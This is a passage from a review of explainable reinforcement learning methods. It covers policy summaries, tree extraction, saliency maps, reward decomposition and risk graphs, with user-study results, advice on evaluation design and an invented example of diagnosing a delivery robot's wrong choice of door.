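Luss and colleagues use this difference to argue against selecting states by the highest Q-value minus the lowest when the goal is to show what an agent is aiming for. They trained a Pac-Man agent to eat ordinary food and penalised it for eating a special pill. The highest-scoring states showed Pac-Man right beside the pill, because eating it would be a serious mistake. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent was going for the pill. The argument rests on a few selected examples, but it follows directly from the formula, which measures how much the agent could lose. It doesn't apply to using the score to find dangerous states.

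In a user study, people had to tell whether an explanation came from this food-eating agent or from one trained to hunt the ghost. The researchers had 32 responses after removing likely duplicates. People identified the agent significantly more often with SSX than with VIPER's rules, which the researchers drew as maps of the game. They also marked fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations as unclear, against more than 25% for VIPER. The task suited SSX because the two agents had different goals. A question about what the agent would do in a given state might have favoured VIPER.

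### Summaries written by a language model

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) have a language model write the description. They record 50 episodes, use a simple program to translate each observation and action into a sentence, and ask the model to summarise the agent's behaviour. They applied this to seven agents in small grid worlds. In one summary, the model wrote that the agent takes 15 to 25 steps to unlock a door, which fits the agent's measured average of 20.25.

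To check the summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of each agent they evaluated and wrote their own descriptions. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the points the students made, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the summaries, with partial matches counting as half in both figures. Every student who judged the statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles" rejected it, though someone who hadn't watched the agent would have had no reason to doubt it.

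In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, those who read the text and those who watched the video did about equally well on all three questions. On one question, the text group was significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model received only observations, actions and rewards, and had no access to the agent's network, so any reasons it gave were guesses based on the agent's behaviour.

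An engineer can test many of these statements by counting. To test the statement that the robot slows down near people, for example, the engineer can count how often it did so in the recordings. The engineer would first have to make a statement such as "the robot is careful" more specific.

### How good is the description?

The easiest way to check a tree or a set of formulas is to measure how often it agrees with the policy. The measurement should include states that the tree reaches when it acts alone, since it may do badly in states the original policy never visits.

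A second check is to let the simpler model act alone and measure its return, to see whether its mistakes matter. A similar return doesn't prove that it acts the same way as the original policy. When Bekkemoen and Langseth replaced a swimming robot's policy with a single action for each of ten groups of states, the average return rose from 306 to 338. The replacement worked well as a controller, but the higher return shows that it behaved differently from the policy it was supposed to explain.

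Size is the third. These are some of the results, with averages for the Voronoi method:

| Method and task | Size | Return of the simpler model | Return of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, Pong | 31 nodes | 0 | 21 |
| VIPER, Pong | 127 nodes | 20 | 21 |
| VIPER, Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| VIPER, running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Voronoi, Mountain Car | 6 formulas | 90.8 | 93.7 |
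| Voronoi, moon landing | 56 formulas | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| Voronoi, two-legged robot | 117 formulas | 226.0 | 313.0 |
| ASAP, Flappy Bird | 11 groups | 458 | 480 |

In Pong, the last point of the score takes six times as many nodes as the first 20 points above zero. A tree with 127 nodes contains 63 questions, which a patient engineer could read in an afternoon. The running robot's tree contains 4,878 questions. An engineer could still follow one path to explain a single action, but could not get an overview of the policy. Sizes also aren't comparable across methods, because a formula with 24 inputs is much harder to read than a yes-or-no question.

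The fourth check concerns rare states, which the other three can easily miss. Suppose one in a thousand of the robot's states is a ledge, and the tree's action at every ledge makes the robot fall. The tree still agrees with the policy 99.9% of the time. If a trip lasts 200 steps, the robot would fall on almost one trip in five, so test trips with the tree in control would soon reveal the problem. But if only one state in 100,000 is a ledge, 50 test trips have only a 10% chance of including one. The engineer then has to place the robot at ledges in the simulator, or search the tree for errors with a logic solver, as Bastani and colleagues did.

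### Why not train a readable policy from the start?

If the agent's policy is itself a small decision tree, the tree describes the agent's behaviour exactly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also argues for training the tree directly because a tree trained to imitate another policy will perform poorly if no tree can imitate that policy well. For example, the robot's network might steer through crowds with many small corrections. A small tree trained to copy them might bump into people, while one trained on the task itself could learn to stop and wait until the way is clear.

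The main objection to training a tree directly is that good trees are hard to find by trial and error. Bastani and colleagues tried this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and after 200,000 runs the tree had reached a return of 104 out of 200. VIPER instead extracted a tree from a trained network, and that tree got the full 200 even though it contained a single test. A very simple policy was therefore good enough for the task, but direct training had not found it. Bastani and colleagues build on the view that neural networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. To get the benefits of both, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* uses neural networks during training but produces a policy that is a tree.

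An engineer can also train a network, extract a tree from it and use the tree instead. For the running robot, this would reduce the return by about 4%, but a tree with 9,757 nodes would hardly be readable. Even the smaller trees depend on simple inputs. The tree for Pong received measurements such as the position and speed of the ball, which the researchers had extracted from the screen. A delivery robot with a camera would still need a neural network to recognise stairs. If that network missed them, the tree would follow the rule for an empty corridor, which would be correct given its input.

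## Combining explanations and testing them with people

Policy summaries show what an agent does but not why, and local explanations cover only one decision at a time. Combining them should therefore help, and researchers have tested combinations that use saliency maps, separate Q-values and estimates of risk. In most of these experiments, one part of the combination helped people a lot and the other helped little.

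### Important clips, with and without saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first earned the game's normal points, the second earned a reward only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers split 133 participants into four groups. Two groups watched random clips of each agent, and two watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group in each pair also saw a green saliency map over the video. Every summary was the same length, with five clips of 21 states.

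In the first task, participants named up to three objects as the most important to each agent's strategy. For the power-pill agent, for instance, they gained a point for naming power pills or Pac-Man and lost one for naming anything else. In the second task, they chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

| What participants saw | Average score for naming objects | Correct choices between agents |
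|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random clips and saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered most. In the first task, its effect size, measured by the rank-biserial correlation, was 0.34 without saliency maps and 0.58 with them. This measure runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.58 means that a random person who saw important clips has a 79% chance of outscoring a random person who didn't, counting ties as half. In the second task, the effect was 0.30 without maps and 0.13 with them, and the latter was not significant.

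The saliency maps did not significantly improve any result, though two of nine tests came close. With random clips, the maps raised the share of correct choices between agents from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062), and with important clips, they improved people's written descriptions of the strategies (p = 0.088). Among nine tests, one or two such results could easily occur by chance. The improvement in the descriptions is plausible, though, because people with maps more often noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man.

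Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the first task mentioned the maps. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good if the highlights were spread widely, because it seemed to be considering more information, but the agent had not yet learned which information was important. People also found the maps hard to follow in a moving video.

Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of which states to explain may affect people's understanding more than the local explanation itself does. Researchers who pick good states by hand and then test a saliency map are therefore partly testing their own selection.

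### Important states and separate Q-values

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, which they expected to be easier to interpret. They again compared random states with those from HIGHLIGHTS, with and without the local explanation. They ran one study with 127 participants using a driving simulator and another with 159 using Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two types of reward an agent valued more, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane.

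Reward decomposition significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS on its own helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to reward decomposition made no significant difference overall in either study.

The combination may have helped people recognise an agent's preference when the rewards were close. One driving agent earned a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the people who saw both HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition, 55% recognised this preference, compared with 44% for reward decomposition with random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random clips alone. But the margins of error for the 55% and 44% figures overlap, and this is one example the researchers give from many comparisons.

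The task also favoured reward decomposition, because a bar chart of separate Q-values nearly shows which reward an agent prefers. In Pac-Man, the researchers determined the correct answers from the agents' actions and Q-values, so the charts and the answer key came partly from the same numbers. The groups with charts saw still images while the others watched videos, so the format differed as well as the information. The results are good evidence that people can read the charts, but weaker evidence that they would understand an agent whose Q-values were wrong.

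### Adding risk to a graph of the policy

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *xSRL*, which appeared at the AAMAS 2025 conference, combine the two kinds of explanation for agents that must avoid accidents. For the local part, they train a function that estimates the future cost of breaking safety rules:

Q_risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c is the cost at each step after the agent takes action a in state s. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the delivery robot's fatal move at the ledge has a Q_risk of 1 and every move at the fork has a Q_risk of 0. A second function, Q_task, estimates the normal reward. Both functions can be trained for a finished agent without access to its network.

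xSRL's global explanation is a CAPS graph of grouped states, with the average Q_task and Q_risk added to each group's box. If a separate safety policy can overrule the agent, a label on each arrow shows which of the two usually made the decision. Because the risks are averages, a box with 99 safe corridor states and one fatal ledge state would show a risk of only 0.01.

Developers can use the graph to look for weaknesses. Shefin and colleagues forced an agent to take harmful actions in the boxes with the highest risk, and at an attack rate of 50% its safety fell by about 72%. They then added a shield, which replaces any action whose Q_risk exceeds a threshold with an action from a safety policy. They varied the attack rate and the type of patch but not the choice of states, so it is unclear whether the graph had found the agent's weakest points.

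The graphs correctly predicted only 63% of an agent's actions in normal operation, 43% under attack and between 32% and 34% after a patch. The paper's introduction reports an error in estimated risk below 33.5%, but its results list errors from 33.2% to 62.8%.

In the user study, 270 people saw the local explanation, the graph or the combination. They predicted what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

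| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, patched agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 48% | 69% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

The graph accounts for most of the improvement. The combination's lead for patched agents is ten answers out of 270. The paper's separate figures for the three patched agents give the graph an average of 64.5% instead of 74%, probably because one of those figures is a misprint. When participants were asked which of two agents was safer, 84% chose correctly with the graph and 81% with the combination. Every group received an explanation, but participants had already watched the unprotected agent fail and the patched one succeed, so some may not have needed the explanation to choose correctly.

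### Questions with a right answer

In each of these studies, participants answered questions that had right and wrong answers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that every user study should include such questions, because an explanation is useful only if it changes what people can do. The first four tasks below come from their paper, and the last two from studies of policy summaries.

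| Task | How researchers know the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | They run the agent | An explanation that names the action gives the answer away |
| Identify the agent's goal | They chose its reward | They have to train several agents with different rewards |
| Identify its next sub-goal | They label the states by hand | Nobody has an objective definition of a sub-goal |
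| Say what change would alter the action | They run the agent on the changed state | A counterfactual explanation often contains the answer |
| Pick the better agent | They compare average returns | Guessing is right half the time |
| Find the fault | They built it in | Real faults may be harder to recognise |

The task used to test an explanation should match the explanation's purpose. A driver who may have to take over needs to predict the agent's next action, while an engineer needs to find faults. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest measuring how well people and agents work together, such as how much of a task they complete or how often they get in each other's way.

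When an explanation is a surrogate model, researchers should score people's predictions against the original agent's actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) asks people to work out an agent's action from a readable model such as a decision tree. Someone who follows the tree perfectly has predicted the tree's action, which may differ from the agent's. Testing a single surrogate also can't show whether another explanation would have worked better.

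Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four explanations directly in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants tried to identify an agent's goal 16 times, four with each explanation, and rated how well each explanation helped them understand the goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

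| Explanation | Correct goals | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence about the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The forecast worked well for the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%), but only because no other agent had negative rewards. SARFA's maps had helped chess players solve puzzles, but here people who used them did no better than guessing. A map of what matters for the next move can help people find that move without revealing much about the agent's goal, so success in one kind of test doesn't guarantee success in another.

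### Designing a fair comparison

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or from general knowledge. But any extra material may make people pay more attention, so researchers testing important clips should also show another group random clips of the same total length, as Huber and colleagues did. If people can choose how long to watch, researchers should record how long they watch.

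An empty explanation is another useful baseline. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people chess tactics with an assistant that recommended moves. One group read useful explanations, for example that a move attacks the king and rook at once. Another read empty ones, for example that the move is the most advantageous. A third got only the recommendations. The group with empty explanations scored highest on practice puzzles but lowest on later puzzles without help, where it scored significantly below the group with useful explanations.

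When participants choose from a list, the wrong answers need to be plausible. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) is a good example. It showed people four examples of a language model's responses, then asked them to pick the model's true objective from four descriptions. Another language model had written the three false descriptions after reading the same responses. Half of the trials used examples that the method had selected, and half used random ones. The study's weakness is that its statistical test treats the 400 judgements as independent, although they came from only 20 people. One person who misunderstood the task could account for 20 wrong answers.

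Small studies often can't detect realistic improvements. If an explanation raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 70%, a study with one question per person needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Asking each person several questions reduces this number, but less than proportionally, because some people do well on all the questions.

Researchers should deliberately build a fault into at least one agent in a study, such as a robot that ignores people on its left. If every agent works well, an explanation that makes people trust every agent will look like a success. The study also needs sound agents, because someone who calls every agent faulty will find all the faults. Researchers should report missed faults and false alarms separately. The fault should be one that people would not expect. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants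 with saliency maps most often thought that the agent whose goal was to lose a life had the goal of eating dots.

Finally, researchers should ask people how confident they are in each answer and compare their confidence with their accuracy. Towers and colleagues found that people who read a sentence about the next action were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only 28% of those answers were right. With the video, 57% of the confident answers were right. An explanation that leaves people confident in wrong answers could be worse than none, since an unsure operator is more likely to check.

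### Why preference and trust are weak evidence

People can like an explanation because it is short or fluent, or because it agrees with what they already thought. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests for explanations, warns that relying on people's ratings can favour persuasive explanations over those that reveal how a system works. Higher reported trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, so a good explanation of a dangerous robot should lower people's trust.

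In several studies, people's ratings of explanations didn't match how much the explanations helped them. The chess players rated useful and empty explanations about equally, although only the useful ones helped them later. The survey had 96 respondents and could have missed a small difference, but the ratings clearly didn't show which explanations worked. In Towers and colleagues' study, people rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. In Septon and colleagues' driving study, reward decomposition improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. People in StateMask's survey reported only which explanation matched their intuition, so the survey could not have revealed a gap between ratings and performance.

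Ratings and performance sometimes agree. Besides their summaries of teams, Boggess and colleagues tested explanations that answer users' questions. People predicted more accurately with these explanations and also rated them more highly. Ratings are also worth collecting because people may not use a tool they dislike. But researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether they agree with performance.

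Objective tasks can also mislead when they are only proxies for the work people would really do with a system. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn against relying on such tasks. Predicting Pac-Man's next move, for example, is a different task from deciding when to stop a robot. The most direct test of explanations for debugging is whether people find and correct real failures. In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts saw car crashes in a driving simulator, along with explanations of how different earlier actions could have changed the outcome. The explanations did not help them diagnose or correct the failures. It is still unknown whether they would help experts.

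### From a failed delivery to a diagnosis

An engineer can combine several methods to investigate a failed episode. In this invented example, the delivery robot reaches a fork and goes through the right-hand door, which locks behind it. The correct door is on the left, beside a cleaning trolley. The engineer has a simulator that can return to any step of the trip.

**1. Finding the critical moments.** The engineer restarts the robot 100 times from each of several steps. It completes 90 deliveries from step 40 but none from step 45, although it doesn't reach the fork until step 48. Someone parked the trolley between steps 40 and 45, as happens on about one trip in ten. From then on the robot always fails, so its choice at the fork doesn't lower its chance of success any further. The engineer therefore also forces it to take each of the other moves at the fork. Going left leads to a delivery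 97 times out of 100, so the trolley did not block the way and the robot chose the wrong door.

**2. Explaining the decision.** A saliency map at step 48 highlights the trolley. The robot may be predicting a collision with it, or the trolley may be hiding the number on the door. This robot has a separate Q-value for each type of reward. For the left-hand door, the collision value is about the same as usual, but the delivery value has dropped from 10 to 2, which suggests that the robot doesn't recognise the door. However, these values are only the robot's estimates, and the replays have shown that the delivery estimate is wrong.

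**3. Check the explanation by intervention.** The engineer writes down what each explanation predicts, then changes the scene at 50 simulated forks:

| Change | Forks where the robot chose a wrong door |
|---|---|
| Trolley hides the number | 46 |
| No trolley | 2 |
| Low trolley, number visible | 4 |
| No trolley, paper over the number | 44 |

The results support the hidden number as the explanation, because a robot that was avoiding the trolley would also have avoided the low one, and the paper would have made no difference.

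**4. Look for the same fault elsewhere.** Rachum and colleagues suggest a behaviour measure that compares an action's probability in two situations:

m(π) = π(a | s₁) − π(a | s₂)

The engineer compares 40 pairs of states that are identical except that the number is hidden in one of them. The total probability of choosing any wrong door averages 0.83 when the number is hidden and 0.05 when it is visible, so the measure, which is the average difference, is 0.78. The engineer then searches recordings for other scenes in which something covers a number, including those where the robot chose correctly. In most of the scenes where it chose correctly, the correct door has a coloured frame. The narrower diagnosis is that the robot chooses a wrong door if the number is hidden and nothing else identifies the correct one.

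**5. The engineer records in advance what would prove the diagnosis wrong.** The engineer added the part about coloured frames after looking at the recordings, so it needs new tests. The diagnosis is wrong if the robot chooses correctly at more than 10 of 50 new forks with plain doors and hidden numbers, or if hiding the number causes as many errors at doors with coloured frames as at plain doors. It is also wrong, or at least incomplete, if the robot keeps failing beside trolleys after someone hangs a second number above each door. A colleague who has read only the diagnosis can then try to predict the robot's choice at 20 more forks. If they do no better than someone who has only watched the failed trip, the diagnosis is not yet much use as an explanation.
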